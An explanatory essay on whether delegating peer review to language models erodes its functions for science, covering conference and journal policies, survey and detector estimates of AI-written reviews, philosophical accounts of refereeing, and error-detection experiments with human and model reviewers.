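# Does reviewing by language models threaten what peer review does for science?

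## How peer review works and how language models entered it

Peer review is the assessment of research by other researchers in the same field before a journal publishes it, a conference accepts it or a funding agency funds it. Reviewers, also called referees, are mostly unpaid, and authors usually do not learn their names. Since the end of 2022, reviewers have had easy access to large language models (LLMs, or "models" for short), AI systems trained on text that can write an assessment of a manuscript in minutes. Some reviewers use a model to tidy their English, while others let it write the whole assessment. Critics fear that science loses something it needs when a model writes the whole assessment.

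### The path of a manuscript

When a biologist submits a manuscript to a journal, an editor looks at it first and may reject it without sending it to reviewers, a "desk rejection", because the subject does not suit the journal or the work looks too weak. Otherwise the editor invites specialists to review it. Usually two to four agree, often after several others have declined. Each writes a report summarizing the paper's claims, assessing its strengths and weaknesses, listing questions for the authors, and recommending that the editor accept the paper, ask for revisions or reject it. The reports are only advice and may contradict each other, so the editor reads them and decides. Published papers have normally gone through at least one round of revision, in which the authors answer the reviewers point by point and rewrite passages or run further experiments. The same reviewers often read the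 revised version. The process takes months, and at most journals nobody outside it sees the reports.

Computer science does much of its reviewing at conferences, which in that field publish full papers and can carry as much prestige as journals. Everybody submits by the same deadline. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, describes the steps in its handbook. Organisers may reject a paper without review if it breaks the rules on length or anonymity. Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read. For each paper they are assigned, they write a summary, list strengths and weaknesses, and rate quality (technical soundness), clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4. They also give an overall score from 1 to 6 and a score for their own confidence. Authors may answer each report in up to 10,000 characters but may not submit a revised paper. An area chair,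 a more senior researcher in charge of a batch of papers, leads the discussion and settles on a decision with a senior area chair. Some conferences reject papers earlier in the process. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2026) splits reviewing for its conference into two phases and rejects the weakest papers after the first, before their authors can reply.

A conference rejection is final for that year, so the authors submit to the next conference and get new reviewers. NeurIPS publishes the reports on the papers it accepts, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) goes further by opening its reviewing to the public. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) points out that research on models as reviewers could start in computer science because some of the field's leading conferences publish their reports,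 while finance and accounting journals keep theirs confidential. Much of the evidence therefore comes from computer science, a young and unusually crowded field.

Grant panels judge plans instead of results. A funding agency sends each proposal to outside experts or a few panel members. The panel then meets to rank the proposals, and agency officials make the awards from a fixed budget. Reviewers can ask whether the methods would support the conclusions the applicants hope for, but much of their job is predicting how well the research will turn out.

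### A younger institution than it looks

Historians date peer review much later than people often assume. The Royal Society of London began asking for written reports on papers in the early 1830s, and Alex Csiszar recounts in *Peer review: Troubled from the start* (2016) that its first two referees could not agree about the paper they were reviewing. In *The Royal Society and the Prehistory of Peer Review* (2018), Noah Moxham and Aileen Fyfe argue that refereeing then served a gentlemen's society by spreading responsibility for editorial choices, protecting the society's finances and guarding its prestige. Many editors elsewhere decided for themselves what to publish, and *Nature* did not require outside refereeing until 1973.

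Melinda Baldwin (2018), in *Scientific Autonomy, Public Accountability, and the Rise of "Peer Review"*, traces the change in status to the 1970s. American politicians were attacking the way public money went to research, and scientists who wanted to keep funding decisions in expert hands presented expert refereeing as what made science credible. The belief that only refereed work counts as legitimate science spread from there. Science had therefore achieved a great deal without peer review, or with an optional version of it. That does not mean it could do so now, because science in 1950 was far smaller and an editor could personally know many of the people who submitted work.

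### More papers, thinner expertise

Peer review is short of qualified reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AAAI-26 conference drew more than 30,000 initial submissions, against about 15,000 a year earlier. Some authors dropped out before the deadline for full papers. The programme chairs, Jenkins and Taylor (2026), count nearly 26,000 manuscripts in *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference*, each with at least two human reports. The committee nearly tripled, to over 28,000 people, so on these figures there were more members per paper than the year before. But a conference cannot triple in a year the number of people who know a subject well, and Biswas and colleagues worry about an ever-wider pool of less experienced reviewers working to tighter deadlines.

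Other venues show the same growth. Submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). ICML now requires qualified authors to review in return for submitting. At ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers had two weeks to review and produced 76,139 reports, according to figures that Lu and colleagues cite. Language models are a proposed remedy, but they are also part of the cause. Submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose 42% after the release of ChatGPT, and the editors attributed nearly all of the increase to manuscripts written heavily with AI.

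### From polishing a sentence to writing the verdict

A language model is a system for continuing text. Developers first train it on a very large amount of writing. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) explains that they then adjust it using the preferences of people who compared several of its answers to the same request. To get a report, someone converts the manuscript into a form the model can process and adds instructions (the "prompt"). The model then generates the report a word or a fragment of a word at a time, each one depending on the manuscript, the prompt and the text generated so far. If the prompt asks for a score, the model generates it in the same way. Chance usually plays some part in the choice of words, so a second run can give a different report. Lu and colleagues, whose prompt was three sentences long, ran the model four times on every paper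 and averaged the scores.

The AAAI-26 organisers built an AI system that made five passes over each paper, examining its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The system could run code and search the web. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. It reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for less than a dollar each. Respondents to the organisers' survey rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The AI reviews included no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

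Most reviewers ask models for much less. Of the ICML 2026 reviewers who told Kim and colleagues they had used a model, 73.8% used it to polish their own text, 66.5% to understand the paper and 37.5% to go through related work. A reviewer can also give the model more of the work, such as finding errors in a proof or a statistical test, suggesting weaknesses, or turning rough notes into a draft. Some models comment on the reviewer's own report. In a trial at ICLR 2025, 27% of the reviewers who received automated feedback on their reports revised them. In the most extreme case, the model writes the full report and chooses the score, and the reviewer only submits them.

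Who formed the verdict matters more than how many words a model contributed to the review. *Assistance* means that a model helps with checks, wording or search while a human reads the paper and makes up their own mind. *Delegation* means that the model forms the verdict, whether or not a human signs it. ICML makes much the same distinction in its 2026 rules, which forbid "delegation of judgement and critique" to a model. It suggests that reviewers question the model about the mathematics and the literature, then leave the chat to write the summary, the strengths and weaknesses, and an overall judgement with three reasons, returning only for polishing.

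ICML does not let reviewers ask a model for a paper's weaknesses at all. This is stricter than the distinction between assisting reviewers and replacing their judgment requires, since someone who reads the paper, checks each suggestion and then decides has only had assistance. There is a case for the stricter rule, because a reviewer can easily slip from one into the other. A tired reviewer might skim the paper, ask for weaknesses, find the list plausible and sign it, submitting as a human verdict a review that contains very little human judgment.

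### How much models already write

The most-quoted figure for AI-written reviews comes from ICLR 2026. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a text classifier over the conference's public reports and classed 15,899 of them as fully AI-generated. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, later used the same labels to analyse 75,800 reports on 19,490 papers, and the 15,899 are 21% of those reports. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) gives the rest of the breakdown as 43% entirely human, 22% lightly edited by AI, 9% moderately edited and 4% heavily edited. ICLR allowed reviewers to use models if they disclosed it and answered for the output, and ICLR (2025) reminded them of this when complaints began to circulate. Emi notes, however, that having a model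 write an entire report could breach the conference's code of ethics.

Pangram, the company behind the study, sells AI detection. Its classifier sorts each text into one of five grades, from fully human to fully AI-generated. Emi ran it on reports from ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT. It graded about one human report in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI and one in 10,000 as heavily edited, and it graded none as fully AI-generated. Although Pangram has an interest in the result, this is good evidence that the classifier seldom flags reports written entirely by people. The test doesn't show how the classifier treats reports that a human wrote and a model then polished, since hardly anyone produced such texts in 2021. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reports, in which the detectors often classed such polished reports as written by a model. Some of the 21% may therefore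 be human reports that a model polished. The classifier can also miss a model's involvement, because a reviewer who puts a model's verdict into their own words will pass as human.

Emi also argues that much of this use is delegation. Scores rose with the amount of AI text in the report, which should not happen if reviewers were only using a model to word opinions they already held. But reviewers who rely on a model may already be less confident or more lenient, so the pattern is only suggestive.

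ICML 2026 offers a rough cross-check because it banned some reviewers from using models at all and let others use them for limited purposes. Kim and colleagues ran Pangram's detector on both sets of reports. It classed 52.2% as human-written under the ban and 37.0% under the looser rule. That leaves 47.8% of the reports under the ban not classed as human-written, but only 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said in an anonymous survey that they had used a model. Either the detector flags too many reports, or some reviewers hid their use even anonymously, or the reviewers who broke the ban skipped the survey.

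Surveys elsewhere give higher and lower numbers. The publisher Frontiers, which wants AI used more widely in publishing, reports in *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) that 53% of reviewers use AI tools, based on a survey of 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025. Use varied widely by region, and NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026) lists 77% in China, 46% in Europe and 31% in North America. In IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025), a survey in the physical sciences, 32% had used generative AI when reviewing, but 348 of the 30,570 people invited responded. These figures count people, not reports, so a reviewer who once used AI to fix a paragraph counts the same as one who has it write every review.

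### What the venues allow

Rules vary and change almost yearly. ICML forbade all use in 2025 and brought in its two-track system in 2026. Apart from doubts about the quality of judgement, a common reason for caution is that manuscripts under review are confidential, and a reviewer who pastes one into a public chatbot has passed it to a third party. In *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review*, Hoch (2025), head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, lists this risk along with loss of rigour, reviewers passing off machine text as their own, and easier manipulation by paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake papers. Confidentiality also explains why a publisher can forbid reviewers to use a tool and still test one in-house, on systems it controls. Under the updated policy of Elsevier, a large publisher, reviewers may use AI to improve a report they have written themselves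 but may not put the manuscript into AI tools (Panda, 2026, *Using AI in peer review with confidence*).

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* addresses the reviewer's verdict directly. Reviewers who use a model to write or edit any part of a report must also submit the assessment they wrote without it, and ICLR treats a large mismatch between the two as misrepresentation. The *Policy for AI in Reviewing* from QIP, a quantum information conference, is among the most permissive.

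| Venue | What reviewers may do with a model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *Science* | Nothing (as of September 2025) | Hoch |
| CVPR 2026 (computer vision) | Not write reports with it, even on a private machine | *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Use only the conference's own model, on papers chosen for an experiment | NeurIPS |
| ICML 2026 | Nothing, or understanding the paper and polishing, depending on the track | ICML |
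| AAAI-27 | Improve wording only; the conference adds one AI report without a rating, which reviewers see after filing their own | AAAI; AAAI |
| Elsevier journals | Improve the language and structure of their own report | Panda |
| PLOS and Wiley journals | Translate or edit their own comments (as of September 2025) | Hoch |
| ICLR | Get limited help with writing, with disclosure and the unaided assessment attached | ICLR |
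| *Journal of Finance* | Draft or edit the report and look up references, after checking the facts | Lu and colleagues |
| QIP | Rely on AI analysis that they disclose and verify, through a confidential service | QIP |

No venue in the table lets reviewers delegate the verdict to a language model, and even QIP requires them to evaluate the submission personally. The venues disagree about how much assistance to permit, and reviewers do not always follow the rules. Of the reviewers whom ICML allowed limited use in 2026, 36.5% told Kim and colleagues that they had done at least one thing the rule forbade. Common reasons were workload and uncertainty about what the rule allowed. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers it caught breaking the rules they had agreed to.

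## What peer review does for knowledge, and the argument that delegation erodes it

A rule against delegating the verdict makes sense only if a human verdict contributes something that a model's does not. The worry about delegation concerns peer review's *epistemic functions*, meaning how it helps people get, check and spread knowledge, rather than its uses for careers and administration. Reviewers check a paper's *soundness*, or whether its methods and reasoning support its claims. They also judge its *merit*, or whether a sound paper is new, important or promising enough to deserve attention. When a paper passes, people who cannot check it themselves gain a reason to rely on it.

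Sociologists and philosophers disagree about how reviewers manage this. Some emphasize the reviewer's skill, while others emphasize independence, membership in the field, or accountability for the verdict. The disagreement matters because a model may have some of these features and lack others.

### Merton: doubt as a duty

Robert Merton, a founder of the sociology of science, thought that scientists share a moral code as well as a method. In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), he gave science a single institutional goal, "the extension of certified knowledge", and four norms that serve it. Universalism requires scientists to judge a claim by criteria settled beforehand, whatever the author's race, nationality, religion or class. "Communism" here means that findings are common property, so keeping them secret violates the norm. Disinterestedness makes scientists accountable to their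 peers. Organised scepticism requires them to suspend judgement and examine beliefs with detachment, by empirical and logical criteria. Merton called this last norm "both a methodological and an institutional mandate", so scientists are expected to doubt claims whatever their temperament.

Merton was writing about science at large, and refereeing is where organised scepticism becomes a formal task. It depends on detachment, a kind of independence in which the reviewer has no stake in the answer, and it requires only enough skill to apply the criteria. Neither requirement obviously calls for a human being. A model has no rival laboratory and no job to protect, and experiments can show whether it ignores an author's name and country. Merton's norm alone therefore gives little support to the case against delegation.

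### Zuckerman and Merton: the referee as deputy

Merton returned to the subject with the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman in *Patterns of Evaluation in Science* (1971). They described referees as "status judges", people whom a social system charges with assessing how well others perform their roles, as teachers assess students and coaches assess players. Such judges also hand out rewards, and so influence how hard people try. Zuckerman and Merton traced refereeing to 1665, when the council of the Royal Society ordered some of its members to review the *Philosophical Transactions* before the council licensed it. Later historians start well after that, with written reports. Zuckerman and Merton thought that the Royal Society, which had a reputation to lose, had turned the mere printing of scientific work into publication.

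Referees help editors with papers that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and they tell authors about earlier work they had missed. But what they do for readers matters most for the question of delegation. A specialist reading a paper on their own problem can judge it themselves, and may be better qualified to do so than the official referee. Someone in an adjoining field who wants to use the result can't, so they rely on the referee to judge it for them. Even specialists would lose interest in new problems if they had to recheck everything they built on.

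Refereeing also affects papers before any referee reads them, because authors who expect scrutiny prepare their work more carefully. Zuckerman and Merton credited this point to Simon Pasternack, then the editor of *The Physical Review*. They claimed that scientists can, much of the time, build on published work "with a degree of warranted confidence", though they did not think referees infallible.

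A referee who judges papers on readers' behalf needs skill and has to belong to the field. In this account, referees are less answerable than one might expect, since readers do not know who they are and cannot challenge them over a bad verdict. Zuckerman and Merton observed that anonymity was already under strain in 1971. Peer review's effect on authors requires even less, only that they believe someone competent will read their work. A model could be that reader as long as authors do not learn how to please it.

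Zuckerman and Merton's evidence came from the archives of *The Physical Review*, which received 14,512 manuscripts between 1948 and 1956. *Sociology of refereeing*, their shorter version for physicists, explains how they sorted solo authors, and the 354 people who refereed their papers, into three ranks of eminence. Referees favoured acceptance in 58% of cases when they outranked the author, 60% when the two were equals and 59% when the author outranked them. These rates should have differed more if referees had deferred to their betters, envied them or looked after their juniors.

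Zuckerman and Merton concluded that referees held everyone to much the same standards. That seems right for the referees of the journal they studied, but most papers never reached a referee. The journal's two editors handled 87% of the papers by the most eminent physicists without referees, compared with 58% of those by the least eminent, and any favouritism at that stage would not show up in the referees' figures. Equal treatment also doesn't make a verdict correct, since referees who decided by tossing coins would have treated all ranks alike too.

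### Polanyi: neighbours who keep one standard

Zuckerman and Merton credited Michael Polanyi, the chemist turned philosopher, with seeing that referees matter more as science splits into specialities. Polanyi wanted to know how science could have common standards when no scientist understands more than a tiny part of it. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) compared researchers to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. Nobody directs them, and each watches what the others have fitted and looks for the next step. They have to be able to rely on the pieces already in place, so somebody has to judge new contributions.

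Polanyi named three criteria for judging a scientific contribution. It must be plausible given current knowledge. It must have scientific value, which combines accuracy, importance for the wider system of knowledge and the intrinsic interest of the subject. And it should be original, which Polanyi measured by how much it surprises other scientists. Plausibility and value encourage conformity while originality encourages dissent, and Polanyi thought science needed this tension.

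An example from physics shows how much scientists can rely on plausibility when they judge a result. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished Fellow of the Royal Society, published experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing on energies of up to a hundred electron volts when they struck a metal wire. If true, Polanyi wrote, this would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists he asked could find no fault with the experiments, but they didn't believe the result, and none of them thought the experiments worth repeating. Polanyi judged that they had missed nothing by not repeating them.

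A reviewer who only checked the methods would presumably have passed Rayleigh's paper. The physicists relied on a sense of how nature behaves that they could not turn into a specific objection, and critics doubt that a model can supply this kind of judgement. But the example supports the critics less clearly than it seems to, because a very large body of physics writing records rather well what physicists currently find plausible, and a model trained on it might also have dismissed the paper. Originality is harder to judge, because the reviewer has to recognise when current opinion should change.

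Polanyi argued that scientists come to share common standards because their specialities overlap. Each scientist can judge their own speciality and some of the work in neighbouring ones. Specialists in those fields can judge a little further on, and the overlaps form a chain from astronomy to medicine. Neighbours agree on standards where their competences overlap, so a roughly uniform standard spreads through science without anyone surveying the whole. For Polanyi, this authority is mutual, established "between scientists, not above them". Scientists exercise it through refereeing, appointments, grants and textbook reviews.

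In this account, a referee's membership in a field matters more than skill alone. Referees are subject to the same judgement they pass on others, and they know neighbouring fields well enough to notice if standards there slip. A model trained on text from every field has no neighbourhood in this sense. If reviewers in astronomy and medicine let the same model form their verdicts, standards might become more uniform than ever, but the uniformity would come from the model instead of from mutual correction. A mistake in the model would then reach all the fields that use it at the same time. This argument extends Polanyi's theory beyond its original use, which was to oppose the central planning of research.

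How much would be lost depends on whether neighbours agree. Polanyi asserted that two referees of the same paper usually judge its value similarly. Zuckerman and Merton found such agreement at *The Physical Review*, where two referees flatly contradicted each other on only five of 172 papers. At two biomedical journals, however, referees agreed on 75% of papers, when chance alone could have produced agreement on 62%.

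### Longino: criticism from somewhere else

The philosopher Helen Longino starts from the danger that scientists who agree with one another may all share the same mistake. Evidence alone never settles which hypothesis to accept. A study might find that two things occur together, but concluding that one causes the other requires background assumptions. Scientists who all hold an assumption may not notice it, so they need critics who do not hold it.

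The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) traces the idea that claims to knowledge must survive other people's criticism to John Stuart Mill, Charles Sanders Peirce and Karl Popper. Longino's *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) sets four conditions a community must meet for criticism to be effective. There must be public venues where people can criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. There must be uptake, meaning that the community's beliefs change over time in response to criticism; tolerating dissenters is not enough. There must be public standards that critics can appeal to, and these must themselves be open to criticism. Finally, there must be equality of intellectual authority, so that agreement comes from dialogue among all relevant perspectives and not from power or exclusion. This does not mean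 that everyone should have an equal say on everything regardless of training. In a later book by Longino, the condition became "tempered equality", as Rolin (2021) notes.

On Longino's account, no single reviewer has to be free of bias, because objectivity belongs to the community. It depends on critics being independent enough to differ in what they take for granted. It also depends on authors responding to criticism and on critics accepting that others may challenge their standards. Longino puts less weight on formal membership than Polanyi did, and allows that outsiders who do not share all of a community's standards may still apply them.

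A relevant objection that a reviewer found with a model's help should therefore get the same consideration as any other, and an extra report from a model might even expose an assumption that all the human reviewers shared. But when a reviewer delegates the verdict to a model, the discussion loses a human perspective, and the author who replies to the report is arguing with someone who never formed the opinion they signed. *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* (Lee, 2026) applies Longino's conditions to AI tools that evaluate science and concludes that scientists should subject such tools to criticism rather than treat them as arbiters.

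Ordinary journal review does not fit the four conditions well. Most reports stay secret, only a handful of people write them, and authors often give in to a criticism to get their paper published, whether or not they think it is right.

### The argument in steps

Xames (2025) put the conclusion of the erosion argument into the title of a one-page item in *Nature*, *The use of AI in peer review could undermine science*. Reaching it takes four premises, with F standing for one of the functions of review and X for some feature of human judgement:

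1. Peer review performs function F.
2. Performing F depends on feature X of human judgement.
3. Delegation removes X.
4. Nothing else supplies X.

If all four hold, delegation erodes F.

To show that peer review "depends" on something in the sense premise 2 needs, a critic has to show more than that human reviewers rely on, say, their experience at the bench. The critic has to show that the job can't be done without it, or that the substitutes are worse. Accountants who add up columns by hand depend on concentration, but a calculator gets the sum right without any. Premise 3 is a matter of degree. The extra AI reports at AAAI-26 removed nobody's judgement, but if every reviewer at a conference signed a model's verdict, nearly all of the reviewers' judgement would be removed. To defend premise 4, a critic also has to consider editors, other teams who repeat the experiment, and readers who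 find the mistake after publication.

The argument comes in three versions, depending on which function stands in for F.

| Version | What review does (F) | What it depends on (X) | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Catches unsound work | Expert skill, and errors unrelated to those of other reviewers | Models find as large a share of real flaws as human reviewers do, fault sound work no more often, and do not all miss the same flaws |
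| Merit | Directs attention to work that matters | A working researcher's sense of what is plausible, valuable and original | Models pick out work that later proves valuable at least as well as human reviewers do, including work that goes against current opinion |
| Trust | Gives people who cannot check a paper a reason to rely on it | A competent person who answers for the verdict | A public record of a model's accuracy, or an editor who answers for its use, gives readers an equally good reason |

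People often confuse these versions of the argument, but someone can accept one and reject the others. The reliability version is the easiest to test, since an experimenter can plant errors in papers and count the reviewers who find them. To test the merit version, researchers must wait years and then agree on which papers mattered. They may not agree, since Thomas Kuhn alone listed five values by which scientists choose between theories.

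The trust version depends partly on accuracy, but readers also need evidence that a model is accurate. Without that evidence, they may have no reason to rely on even a very accurate model. A long public record could give them good reason to rely on one, even though nobody answers for it. This problem is general in science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Hardwig observed that members of a large physics team have to take one another's results on trust because none of them understands all the evidence.

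### Would science miss it?

The philosophers Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright doubt that peer review performs the functions that models might damage. In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021), they argue on purely epistemic grounds that science should abolish review before publication. Scientists would still review one another's work. They would post a paper on a public archive when they thought it ready and revise it as comments came in, and journals would choose their contents from the papers already posted. Parts of mathematics and physics already work much like this, with acceptance by a journal serving as a kind of prize. Heesen and Bright conclude that every effect on the production of knowledge that they can assess with reasonable confidence either favours the change or makes no difference.

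Heesen and Bright's case rests largely on incentives. Scientists want credit, the recognition of their peers, because their careers depend on it. Getting a paper into a journal brings what Heesen and Bright call short-run credit. It reflects how an editor and up to three reviewers, judging the paper shortly after it was written, predict the field will receive it. Long-run credit, which includes citations, prizes and a place in the textbooks, reflects how the field actually received it. Heesen and Bright think long-run credit is the better guide to a paper's value, because more people contribute to it and they have had longer to think. Without prepublication review, hiring and promotion would have to rely more on long-run credit.

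Scientists would also still hurry to publish, because the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first, and colleagues could build on the result without waiting for a journal to finish reviewing it. Reviewers would get back the time they now spend reviewing for journals. Editors currently keep asking scientists to review a paper until somebody agrees, which Heesen and Bright say can amount to picking whoever is most weak-willed. If scientists could choose which papers to read and comment on, many would still do it, out of curiosity or because it helps their own research.

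Heesen and Bright argue that science would not lose much of a filter if it lost peer review. Almost any manuscript eventually passes review somewhere, they say, so passing is informative only if better journals publish better papers. They cite research in which prestigious journals retracted more papers than others, published more exaggerated effects and published papers whose methods were no sounder. The retractions are the weakest of these findings, since more people probably look for mistakes in prominent papers. Reviewers also seldom catch fraud because, as a criminologist they quote explains, "reading a paper is neither a replication nor a lie-detecting device". Heesen and Bright accept that reviewers' comments can improve papers, but expect colleagues to keep commenting without an editor's request.

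Heesen and Bright are less confident about two other effects. Journalists and officials treat "peer reviewed" as a stamp of approval, and nobody knows what they would do without it. Heesen and Bright answer that the stamp may inspire more confidence than it deserves, and that journals could award a better one later, after researchers in the field have assessed the paper. Famous scientists might also attract an even larger share of attention if papers no longer had to compete for places in good journals. Heesen and Bright say that the evidence on this is missing.

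The weak point in Heesen and Bright's case for abolishing prepublication review is the missing evidence. Where nobody has shown that review does any good, they count its abolition as no loss. A more cautious person might respond to the same gaps by keeping review until someone had tried the alternative on a large scale. Heesen and Bright acknowledge the uncertainty and call for research to fill the gaps.

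In *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022), Rowbottom argues that Heesen and Bright overlook the epistemic drawbacks of making the change, the ways in which review before publication may avoid bias, and the harm that could come from scientists publishing more papers.

The burden of changing systems is real but falls mostly once, so it is a reason not to switch but doesn't show that the present system is better. Early review could help reduce bias through anonymity. A reviewer who sees a manuscript before anyone else may not know who wrote it, while everyone who comments on a posted paper does. But it is doubtful how well this works in practice. Samuel Goudsmit, editor-in-chief of the American Physical Society, told Zuckerman and Merton that a competent reviewer could tell at a glance where the work came from and who had done it.

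The objection about numbers has grown stronger since 2022. Heesen and Bright wrote before ChatGPT, when a passable manuscript still took a good deal of work. Authors can now have a model write most of a paper, and an open archive would have no reviewers to stop the weak ones. Polanyi had already defended refereeing on the ground that "cranks, frauds and bunglers" would otherwise swamp the journals. Readers would need some way to choose among the unfiltered papers, and many would probably ask a model.

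If Heesen and Bright are right that reviewers rarely catch unsound work and cannot reliably tell which papers matter, science loses little when reviewers delegate either task to models. Delegation would also relieve the burden that Heesen and Bright complain about most, the hours that scientists spend reviewing. The trust version of the argument is harder for them to dismiss, because they leave open the question of peer review's guarantee to outsiders. But if peer-reviewed status already misleads people, basing it on models' verdicts would prolong an existing problem more than create a new one.

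Critics of delegation can also draw on Heesen and Bright's proposal to abolish prepublication review, which relies on scientists reading and responding to one another's papers after publication. If models did that reading too, the field's considered judgement would be missing from the stage where Heesen and Bright want it. Abolishing prepublication review would move the dispute over delegation to after publication without settling it.

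### Which human reviewers?

Merton's norms and Longino's conditions describe how scientists ought to treat one another's claims, and no journal meets them in full. Schintler, McNeely and Witte (2023), in *A Critical Examination of the Ethics of AI-Mediated Peer Review*, judge AI in peer review by Merton's norms. They add that human review already suffers from bias, abuse and secrecy. They also draw on Ian Mitroff, who in the 1970s set a "counternorm" against each of Merton's norms. In practice scientists sometimes keep findings to themselves, judge a claim by who makes it, and defend a doctrine they should doubt. Schintler and colleagues place scientific conduct on a spectrum between norm and counternorm, and a reviewer's reliance on a model has to be judged on the same spectrum.

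Whether delegation appears to erode peer review can depend on the standard of human review that models are compared with. An ideal reviewer knows the field, reads every line, has no stake in the result and stands behind the verdict. Any model falls short of that standard, but so do most human reviewers. It is also unfair to compare a model's best report with a careless human one. Since erosion means losing something that peer review now provides, a critic who claims it has to compare models with human review as it is, including the errors that reviewers miss and the haste in which they work.

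Human review has become hard to observe because models probably wrote many of the reports at recent conferences. A fair comparison between human and model reviews therefore needs reports from before the end of 2022, or reviewers observed working unaided. But old reports may be a poor baseline, because at a conference whose submissions double in a year, the realistic alternative to a model may be a rushed newcomer to the field rather than the average reviewer of 2019.

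A related problem is that many studies score a model by how closely its ratings match those of human reviewers. A close match is not evidence that the model is good if human ratings are mostly noise, and anyone who trusts those ratings has to explain why reviewers so often disagree with each other.

The ideal is still useful because journals and conferences could address some of the reasons reviewers fall short of it, such as overload, lack of training and secrecy. If a model only matched an overworked reviewer, delegating to it would not make reviewing worse, but the same effort might do more for science if it went into giving reviewers fewer papers and better help.

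## Checking whether a paper is sound

A paper can be unsound in many ways. For example, the treated patients in a trial may have been healthier than the untreated ones from the start, or a step in a proof may not follow from the one before it. Reviewers rarely see the raw data and almost never repeat the work, so they check soundness by reading closely and knowing what tends to go wrong. According to the reliability version of the erosion argument, more unsound work will get through if a model does this reading. Experiments with planted errors test this prediction.

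### Two error rates

A reviewer's *detection rate* is the share of real flaws that they find. Their *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound papers, or sound passages, that they wrongly fault. A reviewer can easily improve either rate by making the other worse, for example by faulting every paper or by praising every paper.

When a reviewer criticizes a paper, the chance that it is flawed depends partly on how common flawed papers are. Suppose that 20 of every 100 submissions are flawed, and that a reviewer flags 60% of the flawed papers and 30% of the sound ones. The reviewer then flags 12 flawed papers and 24 sound ones, so only one flag in three is correct. Of the 64 papers that pass, 8 are flawed, so a pass lowers the chance of a flaw only modestly, from 20% to 12.5%.

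If *p* is the share of papers that are flawed, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In the example, raising *d* to 90% makes 43% of the flags right, while cutting *f* to 5% without changing *d* makes 75% of them right. When most papers are sound, an editor who wants trustworthy flags gains more from fewer false alarms than from better detection. Many experiments, however, have measured only detection.

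Nobody knows how many flaws an ordinary manuscript contains. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for model reviewers, pools verified criticisms from human and model reviewers and treats them as the complete list of flaws, so it leaves out any flaw that every reviewer missed. Experimenters who plant errors in a paper know what those errors are, but they can test only for the kinds they thought to plant, and authors may make different ones.

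### What human reviewers catch

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) sent medical reviewers a paper with eight planted weaknesses. The reviewers found two on average, and 16% found none.

Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger version in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. They altered three published reports of randomised trials and invited 607 reviewers to assess them, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, each paper contained nine major errors and five minor ones, and was assessed by between 418 and 522 reviewers for the *BMJ*. It reports that reviewers found an average of between 2.58 and 3.0 of the major errors, depending on the paper.

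Reviewers seem to be no better at finding the deficiencies that authors themselves leave in papers. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. Training has not helped much either. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four experiments with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports, although the results varied a good deal between experiments. In the one experiment that timed them, reviewers spent a little under two hours on a manuscript, whether or not they had been trained.

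This is a low standard for a model to meet, but it describes a single reviewer, and journals usually ask several. If three reviewers each found 30% of the errors, independently of one another, together they would find about 66%. In practice they would find fewer, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. The experiments are also old and come from medicine. Some reviewers may have stopped listing errors once they had seen enough to reject the paper, so the counts may understate what they noticed.

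False alarms by human reviewers have received much less attention. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* mentions that reviewers sometimes suggest inappropriate revisions, but does not report how often.

### What models catch

The organisers of AAAI-26 used their reviewing system on the conference's submissions and also tested it on planted errors. Biswas and colleagues had a language model edit papers from the previous year's conference, each time introducing one flaw that fell under one of the system's five headings. They then ran the system on all 783 altered papers and used a judge model to check whether each report had identified the flaw. The full system caught 63.9% of the flaws, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt asking for a review.

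The system caught 76.4% of correctness flaws, its best result, and 44.8% of significance flaws, its worst. The stage that dealt with significance had caught 53.3% of those flaws, so some were lost when the system compiled its findings into a report. Any long review process can lose findings this way, including a human one in which an editor summarises several reports.

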